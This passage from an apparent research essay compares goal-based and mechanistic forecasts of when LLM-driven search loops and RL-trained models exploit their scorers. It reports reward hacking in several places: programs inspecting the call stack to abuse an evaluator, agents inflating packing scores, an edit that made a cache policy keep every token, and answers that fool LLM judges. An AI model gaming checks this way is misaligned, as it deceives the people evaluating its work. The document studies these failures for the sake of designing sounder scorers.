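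*Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel, 2026) reports a similar weakness in CloudCast, a task in which programs plan how to send data between cloud providers cheaply. The score is 1/(1 + cost in dollars). Some programs written by Gemini 3.5 Flash searched the call stack, the list of functions currently running, for names such as "eval" and "runner". They then tried to use the evaluator to test many plans and submit the best. Genuine programs scored at most about 0.01, a cost of $99, while the exploits typically scored above 0.015, a cost below $66. The researchers therefore discarded every result above 0.015. This cutoff is crude, because it would also discard a genuine program that scored above 0.015 and keep an exploit that scored below it.

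The CloudCast case also shows that what counts as an exploit depends heavily on the designers' intentions. In AlphaEvolve's search mode, programs may call the scoring function repeatedly, and Georgiev and his co-workers recommend this arrangement. The same behaviour counts as cheating in CloudCast because the planner was supposed to work from the information provided. The score does not reflect this difference, so neither a desire for points nor a selection rule that uses only points would favour the intended kind of program.

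Exploits of this sort are older than language models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects stories from researchers who evolved programs and simulated creatures through random changes and selection. When Karl Sims rewarded simulated creatures for speed, some evolved into tall, rigid bodies that gained speed by falling over. Sims then let each creature collapse before measuring how fast it moved. In another case, a system was repairing a faulty list-sorting program, and the tests checked only that the output was in order. The evolved program returned an empty list, which passed. Random changes don't aim at anything, so selection and a gap in the scoring are enough to produce an exploit.

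### What changed when the score stayed the same

Stories like these show that exploits happen, but not how their rate depends on the proposer. Ishibashi and colleagues' experiment on the 26 circles gives some evidence on this. The coding agents in their loop, Vesper, can read the project's files and run the scorer. In some conditions a second agent, the detector, then reads each candidate and rejects those it judges to be exploits. The researchers varied the proposer, the detector, and whether agents could look up earlier attempts in a database. For comparison, they ran OpenEvolve, in which the model answers a single prompt and cannot read files. Each condition had two runs of 40 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write).

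| Loop and proposer | Detector | Database | Candidates per run | Share flagged as exploits | Highest score | Highest score up to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vesper, gpt-5.2-codex | on | on | 568 | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63110 |
| Vesper, gpt-5.2-codex | on | off | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| Vesper, gpt-5.2-codex | off | on | 742 | – | above 10 billion | 2.63599 |
| Vesper, gpt-5.2-codex | off | off | 452 | – | above 10 billion | 2.63599 |
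| Vesper, gpt-5.1-codex-mini | on | on | 87 | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.61232 |
| Vesper, gpt-5.1-codex-mini | on | off | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.62721 |
| Vesper, gpt-5.1-codex-mini | off | on | 90 | – | 2.63598 | 2.63598 |
| Vesper, gpt-5.1-codex-mini | off | off | 110 | – | 2.63586 | 2.63586 |
| OpenEvolve, gpt-5.2 | off | off | 1,671 | – | 2.41852 | 2.41852 |
| OpenEvolve, gpt-5.2-codex | off | off | 1,510 | – | 2.54142 | 2.54142 |
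| OpenEvolve, gpt-5.1-codex-mini | off | off | 1,487 | – | 2.48092 | 2.48092 |

A score above 10 billion can't come from a valid packing. The circles can't cover more than the square's area of 1, so their 26 radii can't sum to more than √(26/π), or about 2.88. Therefore, in each of the two conditions where gpt-5.2-codex worked in Vesper without a detector, at least one run contained an exploit.

All these loops optimized the same score, so the supposed desire can't explain why their results differ. One difference is the model. The detector flagged none of the roughly 375 candidates that gpt-5.1-codex-mini wrote in the conditions with detection. This model wrote fewer candidates than gpt-5.2-codex, but still enough that a 7.8% exploit rate would have produced about 16 exploits in just the 200 or so written without the database. A more serious concern is that the detector was also gpt-5.1-codex-mini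 and may have missed exploits in its own work. But this model's highest scores were just as ordinary when no detector was running, so it probably produced no crude exploits.

The other difference is how the model worked. In OpenEvolve, gpt-5.2-codex wrote about 3,000 candidates over two runs, and none had an inflated score. OpenEvolve had no detector, so smaller exploits could have gone unnoticed, but any exploit that outscored the legitimate packings would have appeared as the highest score.

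A defender of the intentional stance can reasonably reply to this second comparison that Dennett's procedure involves considering a system's beliefs as well as its desires. An agent that can open the scorer's files can learn about a gap in the scorer, while a model that sees only a prompt has less chance to. We need little information to predict that access to the scorer will lead to exploits, and the prediction fits the result. However, access may not be the cause, because Vesper's agents also used two to four times as many tokens on each candidate and could test and correct their programs before submitting them.

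This reply does not explain the difference between the two models in Vesper. Both could read the same files, and both would have gained the same points from an exploit. The goal forecaster has to add that the smaller model was less able to find or write exploits. That may be true, but the mechanistic account already includes it as part of the proposer's propensity.

The experiment is too small to give reliable rates, with only two runs per condition. Candidates within a run are also not independent, because later ones build on earlier ones. Flagged exploits were about twice as common when the agents could consult the database, but a single unusual run could account for this. The paper's figures for gpt-5.2-codex without the database also differ slightly, with an average of 26 flagged candidates out of 338 in the table and 29 out of 352, or 8.2%, in the text.

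Ishibashi and colleagues also claim that detection improves the results for gpt-5.2-codex, but their table does not support this once scores above 3 are removed. Without the database, the best packing scored 2.63599 with or without detection. With the database, the best packing scored 2.63599 without detection and 2.63110 with it. The smaller model did better without detection in both comparisons, which the researchers attribute to the tokens the detector uses. Detection therefore never produced a better packing in this experiment, and a cut-off at 3 was enough. But a cut-off works only if someone knows roughly how high a valid score can go, and even here an exploit that scored 2.7 would have passed.

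The researchers had warned that a single exploit with an inflated score could dominate the choice of parents and make the rest of the search meaningless. The runs without detection still produced excellent packings. These may have come before the first exploit, but Vesper's selection rule would also have allowed them to come later. Each of its five islands holds at most five programs. The parent comes from the top fifth in 70% of draws and from the rest in the other 30%. In a full island, the top fifth is the single best program, so an island with one exploit and four legitimate programs would still base three in ten of its new candidates on a legitimate program. Saying that the loop wants a high score gives no reason to expect further work on legitimate packings once a score of 10 billion is available.

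### Do more capable models exploit more?

Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models produce more exploits, but two models from one company are not enough to establish a trend. The stronger model, gpt-5.2-codex, produced no inflated scores in OpenEvolve, so capability alone did not determine whether a loop exploited its scorer.

A model needs some skill to find an exploit, but whether it then uses the exploit may also depend on how its developer trained it. In Vesper, the smaller model may have lacked the skill, the tendency to use exploits, or both. A forecaster would have to measure the proposer to find out which.

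A large difference in how often two models write exploits may not matter in a long run, because the selection rule can make a rare exploit the parent of many later candidates. If one model wrote an exploit in 1% of its proposals and another in 50%, both would almost certainly produce one within 1,000 proposals, and the goal forecaster would be right about almost every run. But an average of 1% over many tasks could also mean that a model exploits a few scorers fairly often and the others never. A larger budget would make no difference on those other tasks.

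### How many gaps go unused?

To test the prediction that loops exploit their scorers, we need to know how many gaps the scorers had and how many of those gaps the loops used. Published accounts rarely report this. Georgiev and colleagues set out to report the result of every problem they tried, including the failures. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result in 23 of their 67 problems, matched it in 36, and fell short in the rest. There is no similar count of the problems in which it exploited the scorer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* covers more than 2,300 experiments run by mathematicians and describes exploits as a frequent failure, but doesn't give a number.

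Selective reporting can make exploits seem more or less common than they are. They may seem more common because a list that redefines its own length makes a better story than an uneventful run. They may seem less common because people notice an exploit most easily when the score is impossible, and one that raises the score only slightly may be counted as a real improvement. Gaps in a scorer that no loop used go unrecorded, because nobody knows they were there.

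Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, come closest to providing the missing count. They restored 32 real regulations to the form they had before the authorities closed documented loopholes in them. A language model then wrote strategies for doing well under the old rules, without being told to look for loopholes, and a second model simulated each strategy's consequences and scored it. An evolutionary search, which combined and altered earlier strategies, found 53.4% of the known loopholes.

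When the model wrote the same number of strategies in a single batch, with no selection or feedback, it found 53.8% of the known loopholes. This is about the same share as the loop found, so selecting for a high score did not increase the share in this experiment. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, raised it to 61.3%. These strategies were plans in ordinary language, so the percentages may not apply to loops that evolve programs. A missed loophole is also not always evidence against the goal description, since another strategy may have scored higher.

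We can still use the figures to illustrate how much overconfidence would lower a forecaster's score. Suppose a forecaster who assumed the search wants a high score gave every known loophole a 95% chance of being found, and the search found 53.4% of them. The forecaster's average logarithmic score would be −1.42, compared with −0.69 for one who said 50% every time. A better test for search loops would be to plant loopholes of known value in a scorer, run the loop many times with different proposers, and count how often each loophole is used.

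An overconfident forecast can still be useful to someone who designs scorers, because an extra check may take a few minutes to write, while an exploit can waste a run that lasts several days. Georgiev and his co-workers added such a check when they asked AlphaEvolve to arrange cylinders so that each one touches all the others. Two cylinders that are almost parallel may meet only at a very distant point, where rounding errors could make a near miss look like contact. The scorer therefore required every contact to lie inside a cube with sides of length 100. The researchers could think of this check just by asking how a candidate could get a good score without solving the problem, and they didn't need to know anything about the proposer's output probabilities.

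Saying that the loop wants a high score prompts that question, but it doesn't tell the designer where to look. The developers of AlphaEvolve's critique agent could tell it only about kinds of exploit they already knew, and *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes such exploits as notoriously hard to foresee. The general warning also doesn't depend on assuming that the loop wants anything, because a designer who knows only that the loop keeps and reuses its highest-scoring programs has the same reason to check the scorer for gaps.

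## Can either description predict what a loop finds first?

A designer who knows of two gaps in a scorer may want to know which one the loop will use first. The most direct evidence comes from reinforcement learning, a related method in which rewards change the language model itself. Lyu and colleagues used it to train a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. A second language model, the judge, compared each answer with the correct one and rewarded the answers it accepted. Some judges also accept answers that contain no mathematics, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". The researchers tried to predict which of 14 known patterns of this kind the model would exploit first.

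### Propensity times payoff

A pattern earns a reward only if the model writes it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiplied two quantities they could measure before training: the pattern's propensity, which is the share of the model's answers that consist of it, and its acceptance rate, which is the share of 471 test problems on which the judge accepts it as correct. They express the product, called the pattern's exposure, as the expected number of rewarded answers in a training step of 256 answers.

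In one run, the model appealed to "advanced algorithms" in 2.13% of its answers to claim they were correct, and the judge accepted this claim 61% of the time. The claim's exposure, the number of answers per step in which it was rewarded, was 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61, or 3.33. In another 0.59% of answers, the model claimed that certain theorems proved the answer correct, without giving the theorems. The judge accepted this claim 90% of the time, but its exposure was only 1.35 because the model made it less often. Someone who knows only that the model wants rewards should predict that it will exploit the theorem claim first, since the judge accepted it more often. A forecast based on exposure would instead pick the algorithm claim, which the model did exploit first.

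On its own, the model wrote the 14 patterns in only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers, too few for the training to reinforce. The researchers therefore first trained the model briefly on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of these with the patterns. They did this for three starting models, and each pattern replaced 0.3% of the examples for one model, 1.2% for another and 4% for the third. Without this rotation, the judges might have happened to accept the patterns that the model favoured, and the researchers could not have separated the effect of propensity from the effect of payoff.

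The 36 main runs came next and lasted 300 steps each. Twenty-four combined four judges with hard or easy problems and the three starting models. Nine used three further judges on the hard problems, and three were controls with no planted patterns. A pattern counted as exploited when its share of wrong but accepted test answers rose by at least five percentage points in two tests in a row. This happened in 12 runs. The first pattern exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest acceptance rate in 6 and the highest propensity in 2. In five of these runs, it had neither the highest acceptance rate nor the highest propensity, but it had the highest product of the two, which is exposure.

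Being right in half the runs is still far better than chance, since a random choice among 14 patterns would be right less than once in 12. Payoffs clearly affect what the model learns. One judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, while the model it was trained from accepted it on only 13%. With the same three starting models and the same hard problems, training led to exploits in all three runs with the first judge and in one run with the second. The first judge was also more accurate on ordinary answers, so a designer who chose by accuracy would have picked the judge that led to more exploits.

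The goal description also explains why all 12 runs with exploitation used the hard problems, which the original model solved once or twice in eight attempts. Exposure does not explain this, since patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 never spread on the easy problems. The training algorithm compares eight answers to the same problem and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of answers to hard problems and nearly two thirds of answers to easy ones. A pattern that passes 61% of the time therefore beats the average answer to a hard problem but not to an easy one. A forecaster can work this out without sampling the model by asking what a reward-seeking model would gain from cheating.

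Lyu and colleagues capture the same effect with a second formula,

q · (a − a₀) / √(a₀(1 − a₀))

where q is the pattern's propensity, a its acceptance rate and a₀ the average acceptance rate of the starting model's answers. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this formula scored 0.993 at separating the exploited patterns from the others in the 24 runs with the original judges. Exposure scored 0.974 and the acceptance rate alone 0.937.

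### Predictions recorded before training

Before training began in ten further runs, the researchers recorded which pattern they expected to win and when it would break through. In four of these runs, a rule rejected one pattern outright, as a designer might do after discovering a gap. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of the four, propensity alone in two, and the acceptance rate alone in none. In the run where exposure failed, the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, just above the 26% average for all answers, and the pattern never spread.

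The other six runs started from models with only two planted patterns, which made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. The researchers chose each pair so that exposure and one of its two factors, propensity or acceptance rate, predicted different winners. In four runs, one pattern had about four to six times the propensity of the other but a lower acceptance rate. In the other two, one pattern had a somewhat lower propensity but three times the acceptance rate. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in all six. Because the researchers chose pairs on which the forecasts disagreed, these runs don't show how often the forecasts would disagree in ordinary training.

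Exposure also predicts when the first exploit will take hold, whereas the statement that the model wants rewards does not. In the main runs, the time until the first exploit took hold was roughly inversely proportional to its exposure. For the run with the "advanced algorithms", this relationship gave a best estimate of step 82, with a 90% range from 44 to 153, and the exploit took hold at step 60. All nine correctly predicted exploits took hold within their ranges, although the six in the two-pattern runs were all earlier than the best estimate.

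The goal forecast does better at predicting what happens after the first breakthrough. In three of the four runs where the pattern with the higher acceptance rate did not break through first, it broke through 10, 20 or 130 steps later and had replaced the first pattern by the end. Once an exploit fills most of the answers, the average acceptance rate climbs towards that exploit's own rate, and only a pattern with a higher rate can still beat the average. In the fourth run, the model had stopped writing the higher-rate pattern by then, so the first exploit stayed. Always predicting the pattern with the higher acceptance rate would have correctly identified the first exploit in two of the six two-pattern runs and the last one in five. In the two-loophole calculation, the goal forecast was similarly wrong on small budgets and right on large ones.

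### What carries over to a fixed proposer

In a loop with fixed weights, an exploit spreads through the archive. An edit usually leaves most of the parent program intact, so the child can inherit an exploit that the proposer wrote only once. A high score doesn't make the proposer itself more likely to write the same thing again.

Reward also works differently with a deterministic scorer. A judge that accepts a pattern 61% of the time rewards some copies of it and rejects others, but a deterministic scorer returns the same number every time, so any program good enough for the archive enters on its first appearance. For such programs, the chance of reward is 1, so exposure equals propensity. The size of the score matters later, during parent selection.

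Luck also plays a larger part in a search loop. If each proposal produces exploit A with probability q_A, exploit B with probability q_B and never both, the chance that A appears first is

q_A / (q_A + q_B)

If two exploits occur at rates in the ratio 3.33 to 1.35, the more frequent one would come first in 71% of runs. But in each of the main training runs, the winning pattern had been rewarded 234 to 804 times before it counted as exploited. Luck averages out over that many rewards, so the pattern rewarded at the higher rate almost always reaches that point first. A forecaster therefore shouldn't expect the record of 12 out of 12 to carry over to loops, even with perfectly measured propensities.

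Evolutionary biology offers a closer parallel, because a mutation's success doesn't make the same mutation more likely to arise again elsewhere. Cano, Gitschlag and colleagues (2023), in *Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution*, review a standard model for populations in which new mutations are rare. In this model, the rate of a given change is the number of such mutations that arise per generation, multiplied by the chance that one of them spreads to the whole population. This has the same form as exposure, with the chance of spreading in place of the payoff. In one experiment they review, 284 bacterial cultures evolved resistance to the antibiotic rifampicin. The researchers had measured how often 11 of the resistance mutations arise. These rates differed by up to a factor of 30, while the chances of spreading differed by only about a factor of two. The two most common outcomes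 were in the middle of the fitness range.

This effect depends on how many mutations compete at once. In simulations by Cano and some of the same co-workers, mutation rates had a proportional effect on the outcome when new mutations were rare. They had no effect when new mutations were very common, because selection then acted on many at once. By analogy, propensity should matter most in a loop that builds on each success as soon as it appears, and payoff should matter more in one that collects many proposals before selecting among them.

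### A search for what to forget

We can compare the two descriptions step by step using a documented set of search-loop runs. While a language model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token so that it doesn't have to recompute them when writing its answer. For long prompts this store, the key-value cache, can take up as much memory as the model itself. An eviction policy decides which tokens' results to discard. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, searched for such policies using OpenEvolve, with a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model as the proposer. The scorer used each policy to discard 83% of a different language model's cache and measured how well that model could still do tasks such as finding a planted fact in a long text. With its full cache, that model scored about 95.7 out of 100.

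Each policy computes a value for every token and keeps the tokens with the highest values. It can draw on 17 signals, most of which measure how much attention the token receives from other parts of the prompt. The researchers already had a policy that scored 91.2 with three of these signals: the attention a token receives from the end of the prompt, the average attention around it, and the most attention it receives from any one part of the model. They wanted to know whether the loop could find this family of policies from a seed program built on five other signals.

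| Start of the run | Iterations | Best program | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-signal seed | 500 | Uses three of the seed's signals | 73.4 |
| Same, 9 islands, temperature 0.7 | 500 | Uses the seed's signals | 28.9 |
| Same, 9 islands, temperature 1.0 | 500 | Keeps every token | 95.6 (68.2 after repair) |
| Same, 9 islands, temperature 1.2 | 500 | Uses the seed's signals | 20.6 |
| Same, 12 islands, temperature 0.9 | 500 | Keeps every token | 95.6 (27.0 after repair) |
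| Changed interface | 500 | Uses one of the better signals | 90.1 |
| Changed interface, long run | 1,073 | Uses all three better signals | 90.7 |
| The same long run, later | 1,264 | Keeps every token | 95.6 |
| Seed with one unrelated signal | 500 | Fails the first quality test | 6.2 |

Temperature sets how random the proposer's output is. Nobody recorded forecasts before these runs, so we can only reconstruct what each forecaster would have predicted.

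In two runs, the best program matched the score of a model with its full cache because it had left the cache full. The seed program sorts the tokens so that the k best come last, then takes those k with five characters of code, `[-k:]`. The proposer had dropped those characters, so the program returned every token. The scorer marked the model's answers but didn't count the remaining tokens. Poudel and colleagues restored the missing code and retested both programs with 88% of the cache discarded. The programs scored 68.2 and 27.0, while the researchers' own policy scored 84.6.

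A goal forecaster who knew about the missing count would have predicted this exploit in every run, since an honest policy can hardly beat a full cache. It appeared in two of the first five runs. A mechanistic forecaster would have asked how often the proposer deletes a slice, and could have predicted that only some runs would find the exploit. Those five runs give a rough estimate of a 40% chance per 500 iterations, or 78% (1 − 0.6³) over 1,500. So the goal description identifies the right exploit without any samples, but overstates how soon it will appear.

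The goal description does worse on the second forecast. The interface documentation listed the three better signals, and using them could have raised the score about 18 points above that of the best honest program of the first run. A forecaster who knew this and assumed that the loop wanted a high score would have expected it to try them. No program used any of the three, either in the original run or in the four runs with altered settings, which totalled 2,000 iterations. A mechanistic forecaster who had sampled some edits of the seed program would probably have seen the proposer rearranging the signals already in the formula. Gurkan and colleagues found a similar tendency to return to structures that a chain of edits had already visited.

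However, not all of the 2,000 iterations were fair chances. Once a program keeps every token, its choice of signals no longer affects its score, so after this exploit appeared in two of the runs, selection could not favour better signals among its descendants. The other two runs ended with scores below 30, and Poudel and colleagues describe one of them as too noisy. The cleanest evidence comes from the original run alone.

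The gap between the two families was also smaller than it sounds. According to the paper's list of signals, the attention a token receives from the end of the prompt duplicates a signal that the seed program already used under another name. The researchers' policy scored 87.49 when it used this signal alone and kept tokens in blocks of 20, and the blocks made almost no difference in another test. If the definitions were the same in the early runs, the first loop could have gained roughly 14 points by putting all the weight on this signal instead of 22%.

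Poudel and colleagues then limited the code the proposer could edit to the scoring formula and listed the better signals beside it as required inputs. In one run of 500 iterations, the loop reached 90.1 with a program that used the average attention around each token. The rewards hadn't changed, so a forecaster who relied on them alone would have expected the same result as before. The mechanistic forecaster would have expected new signals to appear, because their names were now in the text that the proposer edits. A defender of the intentional stance can say that the loop has now "learned" of the signals. But the documentation had already listed them before the change, so the defender needs to explain in advance why one listing counts as knowledge and the other doesn't. Both changes were also introduced in the same single run, so either may have been responsible.

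The researchers next launched three runs of 1,500 iterations with the new interface, and two stalled. In the third, the best program at iteration 1,073 combined exactly the three better signals and scored 90.7. By iteration 1,264, the best program kept every token. The slice had disappeared again, this time from code that the seed program marked as off limits.

Here the goal forecaster correctly predicts that the loop will end with the exploit, since the exploit scores about five points more than the honest policy. They would not have expected the loop to find the honest policy first, and in the two earlier runs with the exploit, the loop never found the honest policy. For the mechanistic forecaster, the order depends on how likely the loop is to produce each one. The new interface made an honest improvement more likely and may have made the exploit less likely, since the slice was now outside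 the editable region. But with one completed run, nobody can tell whether this order was typical or due to chance.

Poudel and colleagues give different accounts of whether the proposer was told which region to edit. In one appendix, they say that OpenEvolve's standard prompt never mentions the markers around the editable region. In another, they describe a prompt with an instruction to modify that region. The exploit might suggest determination to raise the score if the proposer had that instruction, but without it, this was an ordinary edit in the wrong place. Careless editing is the more likely explanation, because the proposer had cut another protected part of the program from 22 fields to 5 earlier in the same run, and the paper mentions no gain in score from that. The software didn't enforce the markers, so nothing stopped either edit.

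According to the paper, the scorer was also already checking the number of tokens during this series of runs, which is hard to reconcile with the exploit's score of 95.6. This matters for a forecaster because the exploit would not raise the score if the check worked. A loop on Google's service should avoid this version of the exploit because, according to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, the code around the editable block is immutable and is left out of the prompt unless the user asks for it.

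The search made no progress from the last seed program, which used a single signal, the size of a stored quantity called a key. A program had to score 45 on a small first test before the loop would examine it further and admit it to the archive. After 500 iterations, the best candidate had scored 6.2. The mechanistic description explains this failure. When every candidate fails the first test, the loop discards small improvements along with complete failures, so later proposals can't build on the improvements. The search is then almost the same as repeatedly sampling edits of the seed program. The goal description doesn't explain the failure, because better policies would have scored just as high as before.

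A second attempt to redirect the search also failed. The researchers' policy scored 0.187 on LongBench-v2, a test of understanding long documents, while a policy based on the size of the keys scored 0.264. They ran 500 more iterations with LongBench-v2 as the scorer and their own policy as the seed program, but the seed was still the best program at the end.

### When better signals were within reach

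The goal description predicts better once the improvements are close to what the proposer already writes. Poudel and colleagues pooled 621 simple programs from 13 runs, each a weighted sum of signals, and calculated what share of the weight fell on the three better signals. In all 13 runs, this share was higher in the last generation than in the first. Programs with a larger share also tended to score higher. A forecaster who expected the loops to move towards whatever raised the score would have been right about the direction in every run. The mechanistic forecaster would have made the same prediction from the selection rule, so this result doesn't show which description predicts better.

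The larger improvements to the researchers' policy came from their own changes rather than from the search loop. Their first four searches used a mild test that discarded only 12% of the cache, and the best score rose from 76.9 to 85.5. But when the researchers discarded 83%, the last of these policies fell about 40 points behind existing methods. They then chose new signals from the published literature, changed the test and wrote a new seed program, which scored about 91.2 before the loop ran. The final search shifted the weights slightly and, by their estimate, added 0.2 points. That gain is uncertain, because another table in the paper lists the finished policy at 91.23.

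Both forecasters could have predicted a small gain from such a strong start. People made the jump to 91.2, so neither description of the loop would have predicted it.

### Would a limited agent do the same?

A defender of the goal description can reply that wanting something doesn't require unlimited ability. A person who wants to save money may cancel a subscription before comparing mortgages, although a better mortgage would save more. In the same way, a loop could want a high score and still find the easy improvements first.

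Dennett leaves some room for this. He observes that when an intentional prediction fails, people first suppose that the other person lacked some information or had different priorities. They give up the stance and predict from known patterns of response only in extreme cases. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, argues that everyday explanations are more flexible than this. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him the wrong change, Stich assumes that the boy isn't yet good at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat. Stich meant this as a criticism of Dennett's reliance on ideal rationality, but the defender here can use it to say that the loop wants a high score and isn't good at redesigning policies.

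The goal formula already allows for limited ability because it penalizes the agent for departing from its habits, an idea that *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Braun, 2011) had proposed. But the forecaster has to supply those habits. For the boy, ordinary experience with children is enough. For a proposer, the obvious source is a sample of its outputs. The mechanistic forecaster uses the same data, so adding it to the goal formula turns the forecast into the hybrid.

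To avoid borrowing the data, the goal forecaster could judge by effort and predict that short, simple edits come first. This prediction holds for the missing slice, which takes a deletion of five characters. It fails for the better signals, because replacing one signal's name with another in a formula is also a very short edit, yet 2,500 iterations never produced it. Effort also fails to predict the result of the training experiment. The claim about "advanced algorithms" was no easier to write than the one about theorems, but the model wrote it more often because the researchers had planted twice as many copies of it.

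Without an independent measure of ability, the reply can also fit any result. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone doesn't uniquely determine what an agent wants and how well it plans, and that preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem. A loop that sticks to its seed's signals could be an agent that wants high scores and plans badly, or one that likes familiar signals and plans well. The scorer makes the first reading more natural, but the forecaster still has to specify before the run how badly the loop will plan.

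Sampling a few hundred edits of the seed program would have helped by showing how readily the proposer tries new signals, in a small fraction of the roughly three weeks that the long run took. A goal forecaster could use this sample too. But saying that the loop wants a high score would then add only that higher-scoring programs tend to survive, which both forecasters already know from the selection rule.

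## Is the rediscovery of known tricks evidence of a goal?

In the cache-eviction study, the loop at first used none of the three better signals listed in its documentation. Other loops have rediscovered techniques that were in neither the seed program nor the prompt. If they did so because they want high scores, loops should reach the same good trick from many starting points.

The same would happen under the mechanistic account if the proposer's training data described the trick, leading it to propose the trick often wherever the run started. As with the two loopholes, the accounts' predictions differ for tricks that score well but that the proposer rarely writes.

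### Sixty-seven mathematical problems

On more than half of the 67 problems that Georgiev and colleagues tried, AlphaEvolve only matched the best known result, and some of these matches look like recall. For example, the Hausdorff–Young inequality limits how large a function's Fourier transform can be relative to the function, and a bell curve reaches that limit. AlphaEvolve proposed the bell curve either immediately or after one or two iterations. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that the language model recognised the formula and remembered the inequality. They point out that ordinary numerical optimisation would have produced numbers approximating a bell curve, not its formula. AlphaEvolve also found the right kind of function almost at once for two other famous inequalities. Selection can have very little effect in one or two iterations, so these results are evidence about the proposer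 and hardly any evidence about what the loop pursues.

By contrast, AlphaEvolve fell short on the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality, reaching 1.508 when the exact answer is about 1.5675. That answer is in the literature, but the researchers had restated the problem in terms of the lengths of overlapping intervals, and the model did not seem to make the connection. It had the same supposed desire for a high score as before, but without the easy recall. However, this problem is also harder, because bell curves and other natural guesses are not optimal, so the lack of recall may not explain the whole shortfall.

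On several problems, AlphaEvolve missed a published technique that would have raised its score, or needed help to use it.

| Task | Result without help | Help given | Result with help | Best result already known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a small set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n (lower is better) | No better than 2.6571 | Code for a known construction, Singer difference sets | 2.6390 | 2.6571 |
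| Write a long sequence of +1s and −1s that stays nearly balanced along evenly spaced positions | 200 terms | Advice to try a multiplicative pattern | 380 terms | 1,160 terms |
| Find a general formula for the Hardy–Littlewood intervals | 1.5 | Hints about a published construction | About 1.533 | 1.5675 |
| Find a set of whole numbers with many differences but few sums | About 1.21 | None | – | 1.2715 |

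In a tally of final results, the first row would count as an improvement on the literature, even though a person had to supply the loop with the known trick.

In another experiment, AlphaEvolve searched for small Nikodym sets. Such a set contains, for every point in a q-by-q grid, all the other points of some line through it. Without hints, AlphaEvolve's sets left out on the order of q log q of the q² points. The researchers then added to the prompt that a set could leave out about q√q points, without explaining how, and the loop soon found sets nearly that small. This formula appears in the literature alongside the constructions that achieve it, so it may simply have made the proposer more likely to write them. A defender of the goal description could instead say that the loop aimed higher once it "knew" what was possible. Researchers could test these explanations by giving the loop an equally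 ambitious target that appears in no paper. If only the published formula helps, recall is the better explanation.

### Ranking documents

Two runs from different seeds are a more direct case of apparent convergence. In *RankEvolve*, Nian, Park and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve with GPT-5.2 as the proposer to improve formulas that rank documents by the words they share with a query. One run began with BM25, a standard formula that gives more weight to rare words and less credit for each repetition of a word, and penalises long documents. The other began with query likelihood, which scores a document by how probable it is that its mix of words would produce the query. The scorer tested each program on 12 collections of documents.

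After 293 steps, the BM25 run had produced a program that also compares words by their first five letters, so that "connected" matches "connection", which is a crude version of the long-established technique of stemming. The program also nearly ignores very common words and penalises long documents more gently than BM25 does. The best program from the query-likelihood run looks quite different, but both programs give diminishing credit for repetition, give less weight to common words, reward documents that match several query words, and correct gently for length. Nian and colleagues take this convergence as a sign that effective ranking requires these principles. But they also say that the ideas may have been abundant in the model's training data, or that both explanations may be true.

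The training data almost certainly included these ideas, since researchers had published papers on them for decades. The prompt may also have helped, because it encouraged "information-theoretic" and "probabilistic" ideas, and one of the new parts of the BM25 program uses pointwise mutual information, a standard quantity from information theory. The BM25 seed already contained three of the four shared principles in some form, and only the explicit reward for matching several words was new to that run. The two runs had different seeds but the same proposer, GPT-5.2, so anything it tends to write could appear in both.

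The evolved programs are real improvements. On six collections from the BRIGHT benchmark that the loop had not used, the share of relevant documents among the top 100 results rose from 32.1% to 37.5% for the BM25 run. But this gain is for the whole program, and the paper's ablation study does not remove the tricks one at a time. It compares seeds that allow different amounts of change. Some of the tricks may therefore be ones the proposer tends to add, which survived because they were in programs with other, useful changes.

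Earlier work without a language model offers some support for convergence. Nian and colleagues cite a 2006 study in which Cummins and O'Riordan used genetic programming to evolve ranking formulas that competed with BM25. The random edits could not draw on published papers, although people chose the ingredients, such as word counts and document length. Comparing the 2006 formulas with the new ones would show which principles selection can find without a proposer trained on text about them.

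### The MultiMax probe

Copying is a less plausible explanation in a case from Google DeepMind, where the loop, AlphaEvolve, found a design that its users had developed themselves. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. AlphaEvolve started from an attention probe, which gives every token a score and takes a weighted average. In a very long prompt, the average can dilute a short harmful passage. The researchers' own alternative, MultiMax, uses several sets of scores and keeps only the highest score from each. AlphaEvolve generated about 2,500 designs in one large run, and an early one was MultiMax with an added step that weights the maxima before combining them. The best design at the end of the run was a more elaborate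 variant.

The idea behind MultiMax was widely available, although MultiMax was not the seed and presumably did not appear under that name in the proposer's training data. Kramár and colleagues note that text classifiers have long taken the maximum over short stretches of text, and some earlier probes also used a maximum. They also caution that they started AlphaEvolve with an attention probe. Replacing that probe's average with a maximum is a small change. One of their prompts asked for a "crazy idea" that nobody else would think of, but the early success came from a very ordinary operation.

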